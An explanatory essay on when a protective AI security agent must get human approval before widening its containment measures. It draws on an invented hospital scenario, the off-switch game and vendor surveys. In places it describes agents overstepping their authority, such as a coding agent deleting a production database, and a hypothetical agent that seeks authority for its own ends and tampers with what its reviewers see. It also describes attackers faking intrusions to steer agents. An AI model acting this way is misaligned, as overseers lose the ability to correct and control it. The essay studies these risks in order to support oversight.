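# When a protective AI agent must ask a human before widening its own measures

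## Protective mandates and the limits of an agent's authority

A protective AI agent is software instructed to keep something safe and equipped to act for that purpose. The clearest working examples guard computer networks. Such an agent is built around a large language model, which reads incoming information, plans, calls other software, checks the results and chooses the next step. The agent's protective mandate is its instruction to protect, together with the limits on what it may do. The agent will eventually meet a danger that seems too big to handle within those limits, so its designers must decide in advance what it should do then.

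An organisation's security operations centre is the team that receives alerts from network monitoring software and works out which of them are attacks. Much of that work is clerical. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the firm Dariel, told IT-Online that an analyst "can spend most of an hour gathering information before making a judgement call". An agent can gather the same logs, close obvious false alarms with a reason attached and group related alerts into one incident. It can also respond by isolating a machine from the rest of the network, blocking all traffic to and from an address, or disabling an account so that nobody can log in with it. These steps hamper an attacker, but they also stop whoever was using the machine, address or account for ordinary work.

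Security software acted on its own long before language models. Firewalls drop traffic automatically, and orchestration tools have for years run playbooks, which are fixed lists of steps for a known kind of incident. According to Slankamenac, the change is that software can now read context and choose between possible actions. A playbook limits the software to the steps its author wrote, but an agent that chooses its next step based on what it has just found can choose one that nobody considered, so somebody has to set its limits separately.

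### How much defensive agents do without approval

Some commercial security products already act to contain attacks without waiting for human approval. Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft Defender, combines signals from devices, email and accounts into one incident, identifies which of them the attacker controls, and then contains the devices or suspends the accounts. Microsoft reports 99% or higher confidence in the containment actions, based on its own production data. Device isolation, still in preview, is time-limited and applies only to devices in the incident, and a customer's staff can undo any automatic action. Customers set the level of automation for each group of devices, but even the "Semi" level lets attack disruption run without manual approval, according to Microsoft's configuration guide. The feature relies on purpose-built detectors, including decision trees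 and small language models, so its use is weak evidence that customers would trust a general-purpose model with the same decisions.

SentinelOne, another security vendor, comes closer to that. The company says its Purple AI agent carries out more than 8,500 critical investigations a day, according to Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI*. Customers decide where the agent may respond alone and where it must stop for a person. The figure counts investigations, so it doesn't show how often the agent goes on to isolate anything by itself.

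In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a vendor survey, 70% of security professionals said the AI in their operations centre acts only with human approval, 14% said it can take some remediation actions independently, and 13% said it only recommends. Chief information security officers reported independent action more often (18%) than threat analysts (9%), who work more closely with the tools. In Torq's *AI SOC Report Digital Infographic 2026* (2026), also from a vendor, 37% of teams used AI for containment, although 92% were confident that it could do the job. Only 3% wanted human approval for everything.

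The security company Illumio found a much higher figure in a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports that 70% of them now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. This need not contradict Darktrace's 14%, because the question was not limited to the security team and respondents could presumably answer yes if they had relaxed a single approval. TechRadar's *Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves* reports that 32% in the same survey let AI conduct investigations without human oversight. All of these companies sell security products and they asked different questions, so the safest reading is that containment without a human decision exists in production but remains a minority practice.

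Research prototypes follow the same pattern. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, classified 35 defensive systems and found that 5 (14.3%) plan and act from end to end with little or no human intervention. Of 47 offensive systems, which look for ways to break in, 39 (83%) work this way. The researchers attribute the gap partly to how much risk is acceptable, since quarantining a machine or cutting its connection can seriously disrupt operations. They also report that 85.7% of defensive systems keep an approval gate, but that figure includes systems that only make recommendations and so have nothing to ask approval for.

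### An invented case: the hospital at 02:10

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A hospital runs a defence agent on its network. Its mandate lets it isolate up to five workstations at once if they show listed signs of an intrusion. The agent may not touch clinical servers, firewall rules or accounts.

At 02:10 the agent sees signs of an intrusion spreading through a network segment of 40 machines. One of them, which the hospital classes as a clinical server, controls infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into patients' veins at a set rate. The agent judges that isolating five machines will not stop the spread. Its console would accept a command to isolate all 40.

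Off-limits lists of this kind exist in real products. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* describes how customers can exempt named devices, accounts and addresses from automatic containment. Microsoft advises against this because every exemption weakens protection, but a hospital with pumps on its network may well decide that an exemption is worth the risk.

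### Being able, having permission, and not having to ask

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and who can grant or withdraw its authority. Here the principal is the hospital, and at 02:10 an on-call engineer may have to speak for it. The term comes from agency law. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Law Institute's definition, under which an agent acts "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control".

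Authority is what the agent has permission to do, as opposed to what it is technically able to do. The agent can isolate all 40 machines from the console, but that gives it no authority over the other 35. Zhang and colleagues built their test of AI agents on this distinction. They deliberately left forbidden actions technically possible, so an agent in their test environment could delete files it had no permission to delete. In one of their cases, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account. Zhang and colleagues hold that an agent that oversteps its authority has failed its principal, whether or not harm follows. Their tasks come from office work, software, travel and similar fields, not network defence, but the distinction does not depend on the field.

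In practice, agents can often do far more than they are permitted to do. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) covers a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals, most of whom agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks need. At 31% of the organisations, agents may operate under a human user's identity and so inherit that person's access. Slankamenac recommends enforcing the limits in software. He says a prompt instruction not to disable a privileged account without approval will probably hold, but if it really matters, the agent should lack the permission until somebody approves. Where an organisation has not done this, only the agent's own conduct keeps it within its authority.

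Autonomy is separate from authority. It describes how far the agent may use its authority without a human decision each time. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a defence agent that may sever a live session on its own but needs explicit human authorisation to wipe data or destroy a credential. The hospital's agent has full autonomy over five workstations but no authority over a sixth. A later section on triggers covers how to sort actions by whether they need human authorisation.

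The engineer may see the same button for both kinds of request. But approving the sixth workstation changes the agent's mandate, whereas approving a data wipe in the SENTINEL-RL design is a decision about an action that its designers had listed.

An agent's scope is the systems, actions, data and period that its authority covers. An expansion is any step that takes its protective measures beyond that scope. Isolating a sixth machine would be an expansion, but so would rewriting a firewall rule, which adds a kind of action, or opening patient records to trace the intruder, which adds data. Security engineers use the term "privilege escalation" for gaining access beyond what one is entitled to. CISA (2026), the United States' cybersecurity agency, listed privilege escalation first among the risks from AI agents when it announced joint guidance with five partner agencies in May.

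### Why "keep the network safe" has no stopping point

Suppose the hospital had told its agent only to keep the network safe. The agent isolates the infected machine, then the machines it communicated with, because the intruder may have reached them too. It then has reason to disable accounts, because stolen passwords may work elsewhere, and to rewrite the firewall, because the attacker may have another way in. After each step some chance of an intruder remains, and the next step lowers it. Disconnecting every machine would satisfy the instruction best, because the instruction doesn't account for the harm caused by a stopped pump or a ward that cannot open its records.

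The SENTINEL-RL agent first tries each containment step on a simulated copy of the network. The simulation should catch mistakes such as quarantining the only active DNS server. That server turns names into network addresses, and much else stops working without it.

The mandate "Isolate up to five workstations that show these signs" sets three limits. The agent can isolate at most five workstations, can't isolate servers under any circumstances, and must leave workstations without the signs connected. Ordinary software outside the agent can enforce the first two limits without assessing whether the network is safe. The third is less firm because the agent has to interpret the signs. If it begins to accept weaker evidence of them, it can isolate workstations it would once have left connected and still comply with the mandate's wording.

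*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) shows how engineers can build such bounds. Its agent chooses from a closed list of actions: block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script from a template. The model supplies only the target, such as an address. A separate manager program checks the target against a strict pattern and writes the command. The manager also limits the number of actions in each cycle and enforces a pause before the same rule can act on the same target again. A closed list can still include severe actions, such as deleting files, but a person can read it and know in advance what kinds of action the agent can take.

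Few organisations seem to prioritise defining an agent's authority. Asked for their two main controls on AI, only a quarter of respondents to the Illumio survey chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, making it the least popular option. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Help Net Security that companies plan to lock an agent down once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) suggests a similar pattern, with 79% of security operations centres using AI tools but only 36% having built them into a defined workflow.

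### The rule

A bounded mandate will sometimes be too small, as the hospital's appears to be at 02:10. Under the rule that the following sections examine, the agent may judge its measures insufficient, but only a human may expand them. If the agent concludes that five isolations are too few, it should promptly send an escalation request, which asks a human reviewer to decide on a proposed expansion. It may not carry out the expansion until the reviewer approves it, chiefly because an agent that has misread the danger will also misjudge the remedy.

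OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, contains the closest published statement of the rule. It requires a "scope of autonomy" that fixes which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the assistant must pause for approval. The assistant must keep to that scope even when stepping outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. If the assistant cannot complete the task within the scope, or if a broader scope would substantially improve the result, it should notify the user and seek approval. Every scope must include a shutdown timer. Any sub-agents work under the same limits, so the hospital's agent could not start a second agent with a fresh allowance of five.

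OpenAI wrote this document for assistants in general, with examples such as booking a trip or fixing code. A pause usually does little harm in those tasks, but an attacker can take advantage of one. OpenAI also admits that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

The rule requires an agent to get approval before widening its own measures, not before every action. Many teams come close to requiring approval for every action. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), 57% had a human review every AI verdict before closing an alert. OpenAI considers it impractical to confirm every step of a multi-step task, and Slankamenac warns that a team can automate a whole investigation and still leave the response waiting for one person.

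*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares human review with automatic action in a simulator, using 73 attack cases. Human review of every alert contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes and required 76 reviews a day. In the automatic version, the model isolated the suspect at once if it was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed alerts it judged benign and passed the rest to a person. The median fell to 8.9 minutes and the reviews to 6 a day, but this version contained only 17 attacks because the model dismissed others as harmless, and 2 of its 16 daily actions hit innocent users or machines. These are simulated results for one model, and a better model would change them. The paper concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of high-confidence steps with a small reach, which is roughly the authority a bounded mandate grants.

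The other alternative to the rule is supervision after the fact, in which the agent acts as it sees fit and people later review the record and reverse what they dislike. This depends on having a record, and only 49% of the Illumio respondents said they can see and audit every action an agent takes. The harm must also still be reversible when someone reviews it.

If the agent at the hospital needed approval for every action, all 40 machines would still be connected at 02:10 while it waited for its first answer. If humans only reviewed its actions afterward, it could isolate all 40, including the pump controller, and the engineer would find out from the log. Under the rule, it isolates five workstations immediately and asks about the other 35 machines, which stay connected until somebody replies.

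## Why ask instead of acting: the argument and its objections

At the hospital, the rule leaves 35 machines connected to a network that may have an intruder on it. The agent could isolate them within seconds, so anyone who defends the rule has to explain why it should wait for an engineer who may still be asleep. The case for waiting rests on five premises:

- An agent with a mandate to protect can always find a reason for more protection.
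- Its judgement that current measures fall short may rest on a false alarm, or on evidence that an attacker planted.
- Agents and organisations rarely give authority back once somebody has taken it.
- People know things that the agent doesn't, and they answer for the result.
- Asking usually costs less than a wrong expansion.

The evidence for these premises is uneven, and the last one fails in some emergencies.

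### Why the agent's own judgement is not enough

An agent told only to keep the network safe has no stopping point, as the previous section explained. Its goal could also count the harm to every ward it cuts off, but *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that nobody can write down all such harms in advance. The paper compares the problem to employment contracts, which economists treat as incomplete because no contract covers every situation. An agent that counts only some of the harms will stop somewhere, but perhaps not where the hospital would have wanted.

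The agent may also be wrong about the danger. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual article about AI that writes, defends and attacks software, collects evidence that a language model's security judgements can be fragile. In one study, GPT-4 was asked whether pieces of code were vulnerable. Its answer changed in about one case in six after trivial renaming, and in about one in four after unrelated library functions were added. GPT-4 is an old model and the task was code review, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a current agent would misread an intrusion. Deception is a more lasting problem, because an attacker who knows which signs the hospital's agent looks for can produce them. An attacker who wants to take the hospital offline could fake an intrusion on 40 machines and get the agent to take it offline.

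OpenAI gives a related example in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec. A user tells the assistant to carry out the security updates listed on a company wiki page, but somebody has tampered with the page, adding instructions to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The assistant should report what looks wrong and ask for confirmation before changing anything.

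Asking a human only helps here if the human has or can get information the agent lacks. An engineer who sees only the same faked signs will probably reach the same conclusion as the agent. But another engineer might remember that a contractor is updating that part of the network tonight, or phone the ward to check.

The premise about giving authority back has the weakest support. Ghanem describes how people overseeing automation often begin by approving each action, then watch a stream of actions, and eventually just read a summary afterwards. People stop checking a system that is usually right, and managers remove approval steps that slow it down. Likewise, most respondents to the Illumio survey in the previous section had relaxed approvals within a year. These are cases of organisations loosening their own controls, which isn't evidence that an agent would refuse to reconnect 40 machines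 it had isolated in an emergency. An expiry date would also solve much of the problem, because each block would lapse, and the extra authority with it, unless somebody renewed it. The premise therefore supports time limits at least as strongly as it supports asking. Asking also means that somebody knows about the extra authority and can take it back early.

A stronger argument for asking is that people hold information the agent lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knew exactly what its human wanted could choose something disastrous if it lacked one key fact. At the hospital, the agent may know far more than the engineer about network traffic, but the engineer can find out which patients are on a pump.

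Responsibility is a separate matter from information. Ghanem argues that three functions remain with people however good the tools become: deciding what the system ought to do, answering for what it does, and stopping it from outside when its internal checks may have failed. The second claim rests on current law and organisational practice, and Ghanem accepts that a jurisdiction could choose otherwise. The article describes a 2025 incident in which an agent on a coding platform deleted a live production database during a declared code freeze. The vendor's chief executive had to answer for it in public. The agent's instructions did not limit the damage, but the data survived because the platform had kept a snapshot that let somebody undo the deletion.

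### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put the case for asking into mathematical form. A robot is considering an action that is worth an amount *U* to a human. *U* may be positive or negative, and the robot doesn't know which. The robot has three choices:

- It can carry out the action at once and bypass the human, who then receives *U*.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human either lets it proceed, which yields *U*, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.
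- It can switch itself off, which also yields 0.

The robot's only aim is the human's benefit. When the game is applied to a protective agent, the action is an expansion, the announcement is an escalation request, and switching off means leaving the current measures in place. *U* is then the difference the expansion makes compared with stopping at five isolations, and it already includes any damage the intruder would do in the meantime.

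An agent that decides alone must make the same choice whatever the expansion's value *U* turns out to be. It acts if the expected value E[*U*] is positive and otherwise does nothing, so deciding alone is worth max(E[*U*], 0). A human who judges perfectly approves the expansion when *U* is positive and refuses it when *U* is negative, so asking is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. This is never less than max(E[*U*], 0), and it is strictly more whenever the agent thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

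Suppose the hospital agent's expansion has a 0.7 chance of being worth +10, because it stops a real intrusion, and a 0.3 chance of being worth −40, because the alarm is false and the agent has cut off an infusion pump controller. The three options compare as follows:

- If the agent acts, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5.
- If it does nothing, the value is 0.
- If it asks a perfect reviewer, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

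The agent is probably right about the intrusion, but it still shouldn't act alone. Even an agent that is 99% sure does slightly better by asking (9.9, against 9.5 for acting alone), although a modest drawback to asking would cancel that gain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain the result by treating the human's answer as information about *U*. Free information cannot make rational decision-makers worse off on average, because they can ignore it. The robot in their model has a reason to keep its off switch working as long as it is uncertain about *U* and trusts the human's answers. If it becomes certain of *U*, waiting for the human's answer remains optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

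### When the reviewer makes mistakes

No engineer judges perfectly at 02:10. If the reviewer approves every good expansion but also 86.4% of the bad ones, asking is worth 7 − 0.3 × 0.864 × 40, or about −3.4. A later section covers how often reviewers actually catch dangerous commands.

| Reviewer | Agent acts | Agent does nothing | Agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | −5 | 0 | 7 |
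| Flips a coin | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Approves all good and 86.4% of bad expansions | −5 | 0 | −3.4 |

Asking this reviewer is better than letting the agent act alone but worse than doing nothing. Deciding by coin flip would be better than asking the reviewer, because it would lead to more refusals, and refusal is the safer answer in this example. The reviewer would have to approve fewer than about 58% of the bad expansions for asking to be better than doing nothing. A hospital whose reviewers can't manage that should improve the reviewing or refuse such requests by default, but it has no reason to let the agent act alone.

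Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do allow for human error, but of a milder kind. Their "noisily rational" human approves an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. Under this formula, mistakes are most likely when little is at stake, and the chance of approving a harmful action never exceeds one half, so no value of β fits a reviewer who approves 86.4% of bad expansions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalises the model to any kind of human error and any belief the robot might have, and shows that the robot's choice then depends on only five statistics.

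For the case where the agent's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive what the agent gains by asking:

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here μ is the agent's best estimate of *U*, and σ² measures the agent's uncertainty. π′ is how quickly the human's chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the agent's best guess. Asking is better than acting when the agent is unsure and the human's answers depend on the action's real merits, but worse when the agent is sure and the human often overrules it for no good reason. If the human's answers have nothing to do with the merits, π′ is zero and asking cannot help.

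Under the model, when Δ is negative, the agent should do nothing if μ is negative and act without asking if μ is positive. The paper's example of acting without asking is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

A confident protective agent could treat its reviewer like the toddler. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the expansion is worth +10 and a 10% chance that it is worth −40. Acting without asking is worth 5. Asking the reviewer who approves too much is worth about 5.5, and leniency alone never makes asking worse than acting. But if the same reviewer also refuses one good expansion in ten, the value of asking falls to about 4.6, and an agent that simply maximised expected value would act without asking.

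The game therefore supports asking in most cases but doesn't establish a rule without exceptions. The further argument for such a rule is that the agent identifies exceptions using its own estimates, which can be wrong. Suppose the true chance that the expansion is good is 70%, but planted evidence has pushed the agent's estimate to 85%. The agent calculates that acting alone is worth +2.5, when it is really worth −5. It can also misjudge the reviewer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct, while an underconfident one will be ineffective. Their remedy is to make the agent's uncertainty accurate. A designer who can't guarantee that has good reason to prevent the agent from acting without asking, but should expect to lose some value in the cases where the agent was right.

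### When the agent knows more than the reviewer

In the original game, the human has all the relevant information that the robot has, but a protective agent that has read thousands of log entries has information the human lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where each side sees only part of the situation. It shows that the best joint strategy sometimes has the agent act without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational and both have the same goal.

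Their example is about deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent knows whether the deletion code is of a legacy type, written for 1.0, or a modern type, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the human must decide without knowing the type of code. The human's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which yields an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, with the human answering as before. Running legacy code on the wrong version loses only 1, so it is worth doing without asking, but running modern code on the wrong version crashes the computer.

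This argument supports letting an agent act alone when the possible harm is small. It is much weaker against asking in general, because the agent in the example can't tell the human what it has seen. If the agent named the type of code in its request, the human could approve just the two combinations with positive values, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can communicate everything it has observed, the human can make every decision with no loss.

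No request can contain every log entry, and partial communication is less dependable than full communication. Garber and colleagues show that letting the agent send a limited message, or giving the human more information, can sometimes mean that the best strategy involves less asking. The agents in their model are free to choose whether to ask. An agent under a fixed rule must ask anyway, so the rule will sometimes lead to a worse outcome than the best strategy would, and the loss will be greater when requests leave out what the reviewer needs. The model also assumes a rational human, a single decision and feedback that takes no time or effort, none of which describes a hospital under attack.

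### Could a second AI review the request?

If speed and knowledge are the trouble with human reviewers, the hospital could have another model check the agent's requests. Whether this works depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes, and Ghanem gives a way to express that. Let *b* be the chance that one system makes an error in a given situation and *t* the chance that its checker misses the error. The average rate at which errors get past both is

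E[*b*] E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

The covariance between two models' errors is positive when situations that are hard for one are also hard for the other. Suppose each model misreads 10% of situations. If their errors are unrelated, both will misread the same situation about 1% of the time. If they make all the same errors, for example because the same faked log entries fool both, that figure is 10% and the second model catches none of the first's mistakes.

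Ghanem developed this for software that one model writes and another tests, and the evidence comes from that field. In one experiment Ghanem cites, a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program reduced the average number of failures from roughly 387 to 131. In another, combining five versions delivered less than half of the improvement that would have been possible if their errors had been unrelated. Both results come from preprints about code, so they illustrate the pattern but don't provide a rate for defence agents. Buying the second model from a different vendor does not guarantee independence, since vendors train on overlapping data. Ghanem prefers checks that don't use a learned model at all. An ordinary program with a list of clinical servers would catch the pump controller every time, however convincing the fake intrusion was.

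A second AI can filter out bad requests in this way, but it cannot decide that the hospital should accept the risk of isolating 40 machines unless the hospital has already given it that authority.

### Attacks that move faster than people

Asking takes time, which the off-switch game leaves out. If the agent is 90% sure and the reviewer never errs, acting is worth 5 and asking is worth 9 minus the loss from waiting. Acting is therefore better if that loss exceeds 4. In the earlier example, where the agent was only 70% sure, no delay could justify acting alone, because doing nothing was already better. The objection therefore applies mainly when the agent is confident and right to be. A later section gives figures on how fast attacks move.

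Ghanem accepts that people can't approve every urgent step, and rejects human involvement as a default. The article holds that higher autonomy is justified under these conditions:

- Somebody can reverse the action.
- A check that is independent of the agent exists, and somebody has measured how independent it is.
- The decision has to come sooner than a competent person could review it.
- So many requests would arrive that reviewers would start approving them automatically.
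- Delay itself helps the attacker.

The detailed rule in the article doesn't require all of these at once. An agent may generally act without approval for each step if the action is easy to reverse or easy to check independently, and if there is no time for a review. It must stay inside an "action envelope", a set of permitted actions and limits that an accountable person has fixed in advance. People can veto actions as they happen, and they audit a sample afterwards. If an action could do severe harm or would be hard to undo, and there is time for an informed review, a person should approve it first. An agent may isolate a production machine without approval if the organisation has tested automatic restoration. Otherwise a person approves each isolation.

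Ghanem cites a 2025 contest run by DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, as evidence of the benefits of autonomy. Systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. A wrong patch in a contest harms nobody, so the result supports autonomy for work that is easy to check but provides little evidence about disconnecting hospital equipment. Ghanem's article includes no experiment and leaves each organisation to set the thresholds for "severe" and "easy to reverse".

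Judged by these conditions, the hospital's limit of five may well be too low. Staff can reconnect a workstation, and if they have tested doing so, they could have let the agent isolate all the ordinary workstations in the segment. A person would still have to approve isolating the pump controller. But the agent can't raise the limit itself at 02:10. Ghanem holds that people must always decide changes to an action envelope, and wants each widening recorded with the approver's name. An action outside the envelope that cannot wait is, in the article's words, "simply not available to the machine".

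Ghanem's answer to fast attacks is thus to have a human decide in advance, through what later sections call a pre-authorised measure. This works for foreseen emergencies, but if nobody foresaw the emergency, the agent may be right, the engineer may be asleep, and the hospital may lose machines that the agent could have saved. Defenders of the rule have to accept that loss in order to prevent the agent from widening its measures when it shouldn't.

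### Should a well-intentioned agent use its own judgement?

A natural objection is that such a rule suits an untrustworthy agent, and that an agent that really cares about the hospital should do what is best for it. The off-switch game partly answers this, because the robot in it aims only to benefit the human and still does better by asking. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written down how they want their models to behave in such cases, and their approaches differ.

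OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and kept the strict position on scope described in the previous section. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a model booking a business trip to London within $4,000 and 24 hours may not exceed those limits, even for the user's benefit. Vague instructions don't widen the scope either. In another example, a user asks the model to get a $150 flight change fee cancelled by any means, and the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. thezvi's blog commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, which quotes the new text, adds that a model may not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or taking it indirectly.

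The revised document also covers an agent that is sure what answer it would get. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI allows a model to raise overlooked consequences and help a user reconsider, but tells it not to treat a predicted decision as one the user has already made. At the hospital, the agent may well be right that any sensible engineer would approve isolating the other 35 machines, but it still doesn't have that approval.

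In the October 2025 version, OpenAI separately told its models to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to keep each action in proportion to the goal. It counted "expanding permissions to systems or data" as a side effect, along with spending money and deleting files. It preferred steps that the assistant could reverse without help, and it recommended backups and trial runs before anything irreversible. These instructions apply even within the agreed scope, so if the hospital's agent had permission to isolate five workstations, it would still have to choose the five that would cause the least disruption.

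The October 2026 revision moved this principle from root level, where no user or developer could override it, to user level, where they can override it explicitly. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new text also gives clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals. thezvi regrets the demotion but notes the assessment of Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it changes nothing in practice because users could already do as much. The change seems compatible with requiring a protective agent to ask before widening its measures, since it lets the principal accept more disruption but doesn't let the agent accept it on the principal's behalf. A root-level rule still requires a model to treat its side effects as real, even when it appears to be in a test, unless somebody has explicitly told it otherwise.

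CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the revision containing that clause followed growing scrutiny of OpenAI after it disclosed that an autonomous agent had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during testing. Like the earlier version, the new text is evidence of what the company wants, not of what an agent will do.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the intended values and behaviour of its Claude models, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good judgement to relying on firm rules. It sees a place for such rules where errors would have severe consequences, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, and where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Widening protective measures during an attack can meet all three conditions. A mistake may stop a pump, the agent has to judge from incomplete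 evidence, and an attacker who knows that a serious enough alarm will give the agent more authority has a reason to create one.

Anthropic is nearly as firm as OpenAI on human oversight. It asks Claude not to undermine appropriate oversight even when Claude is confident in its reasoning, and ranks this above acting ethically where the two seem to conflict. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. A model's good intentions therefore can't justify undermining oversight if no one else has verified them.

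Anthropic distinguishes this from obedience. Claude need not do whatever a user says, but it should not actively undermine the people who properly act as a check on it, for instance when they tell it to stop. At the hospital, an agent that followed this rule could tell the engineer that five isolations are too few and that refusing more would be a mistake, but if the engineer refused, it could not isolate the machines anyway. According to thezvi, the revised Model Spec contains a similar duty for a model to flag its disagreements with decisions and support attempts to correct it or shut it down. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialised ones don't fully fit it, so a buyer can't assume that a purpose-built security agent follows it.

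### An agent that asks in order to gain power

The arguments so far concern agents that make honest mistakes. An agent that wanted more authority for its own sake could also ask for it, and might prefer to, because an approved expansion attracts less suspicion than an unauthorized one. The proof in the off-switch game doesn't cover this case, since it assumes a robot with no aims of its own. OpenAI forbids its models to accumulate credentials, data or other resources as ends in themselves, but a reviewer reading a request at 02:10 can't see the motive behind it.

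The reviewer also tends to see only what the agent chooses to show. Garber and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which an assistant that shares the human's goals can still have an incentive to tamper with what the human observes. An agent with goals of its own would have more reason to do so. A partial defence is to take the evidence in a request from a source the agent can't edit, such as the network's logs.

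Requiring the agent to ask is still better than letting it widen its measures on its own. The request creates a record before the expansion happens and gives someone the chance to refuse. The value of that chance depends on the reviewer and on whether the agent can ask again after a refusal. If each reviewer approves 86.4% of bad expansions, and the agent takes a refused request to a second reviewer who decides independently, about 98% of bad expansions will be approved. The second reviewer therefore needs to see that the first one refused the request.

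## What should trigger a request

A protective agent that must ask before widening its measures needs a working definition of "widening". A trigger is a condition that requires the agent, or the software around it, to send an escalation request. If the hospital's triggers are too narrow, its agent will exceed its mandate without telling anyone. If they are too broad, the on-call engineer will get so many requests that the important one will be hard to pick out.

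Most published practice comes from coding agents. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found that 15 pause for human approval at some point. Some ask before every action. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode let the agent work freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the system, and ask only when it tries to reach outside. Others decide whether to ask by comparing each command with a list of dangerous patterns or estimating its risk, and Microsoft's Agent Framework lets the agent ask when its confidence drops. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper, adds novelty and gradual drift over a long series of actions as triggers.

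### Six kinds of trigger

A scope boundary trigger requires the agent to ask before any action outside its mandate, such as isolating a sixth workstation or any clinical server. Any such action is by definition an expansion. The other five triggers below can also apply to actions within the agent's scope that the principal would want to see first. A boundary doesn't limit the harm an agent can do inside it. Wang and colleagues trace the 2025 database deletion mentioned in the previous section to an overly broad sandbox configuration, which let Replit's coding agent write to production systems during a development task. The check also depends on accurate records. If the hospital's asset list describes the pump controller as a workstation, the agent will treat it as one.

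Several published designs make the agent ask before doing anything irreversible. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing corporate agents, suspends sensitive, irreversible or high-impact actions until a person authorises them. Its examples include permanently blocking a bank account and restarting a safety-critical industrial process. An irreversibility trigger covers deleted files and sent messages well, but it misses actions that cause harm before anyone reverses them. People can easily misjudge whether an action is reversible if they look at the command instead of its consequences. The hospital's staff could reconnect the pump controller in seconds, but by then a patient may have missed part of a dose.

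Counting the affected systems is a rough way to limit the damage from one mistake. With a limit of ten machines per step, an agent that misread one log could not disconnect a whole ward. But a count gives every machine the same weight, so disconnecting the pump controller adds only one. The result also depends on whether the software counts indirect effects, since quarantining a DNS server affects one machine directly but stops work on hundreds.

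A budget limits how many actions the agent can take in a period or an incident, and the agent has to ask once it reaches the limit. This stops an agent stuck in a loop and contains systematic errors, such as a detection rule that flags every machine after a software update. A budget doesn't help when a single action could cause a disaster. An attacker could also exploit it by faking signs of intrusion on five unimportant workstations. The agent would use up its budget on them and then have to wait for the engineer when the real intrusion began. Designers can also get a budget wrong by letting it reset too easily, for example whenever the agent restarts.

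Under a low-confidence trigger, the agent asks a human when its confidence falls below a threshold. This suits ambiguous evidence but misses confident mistakes, and a convincing fake intrusion makes the agent more confident and so less likely to ask. In the simulated operations centre described earlier, the model passed uncertain alerts to a person but closed real attacks that it had judged benign. An 80% threshold also means little unless the agent is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The hospital can check this only by comparing past estimates with what happened.

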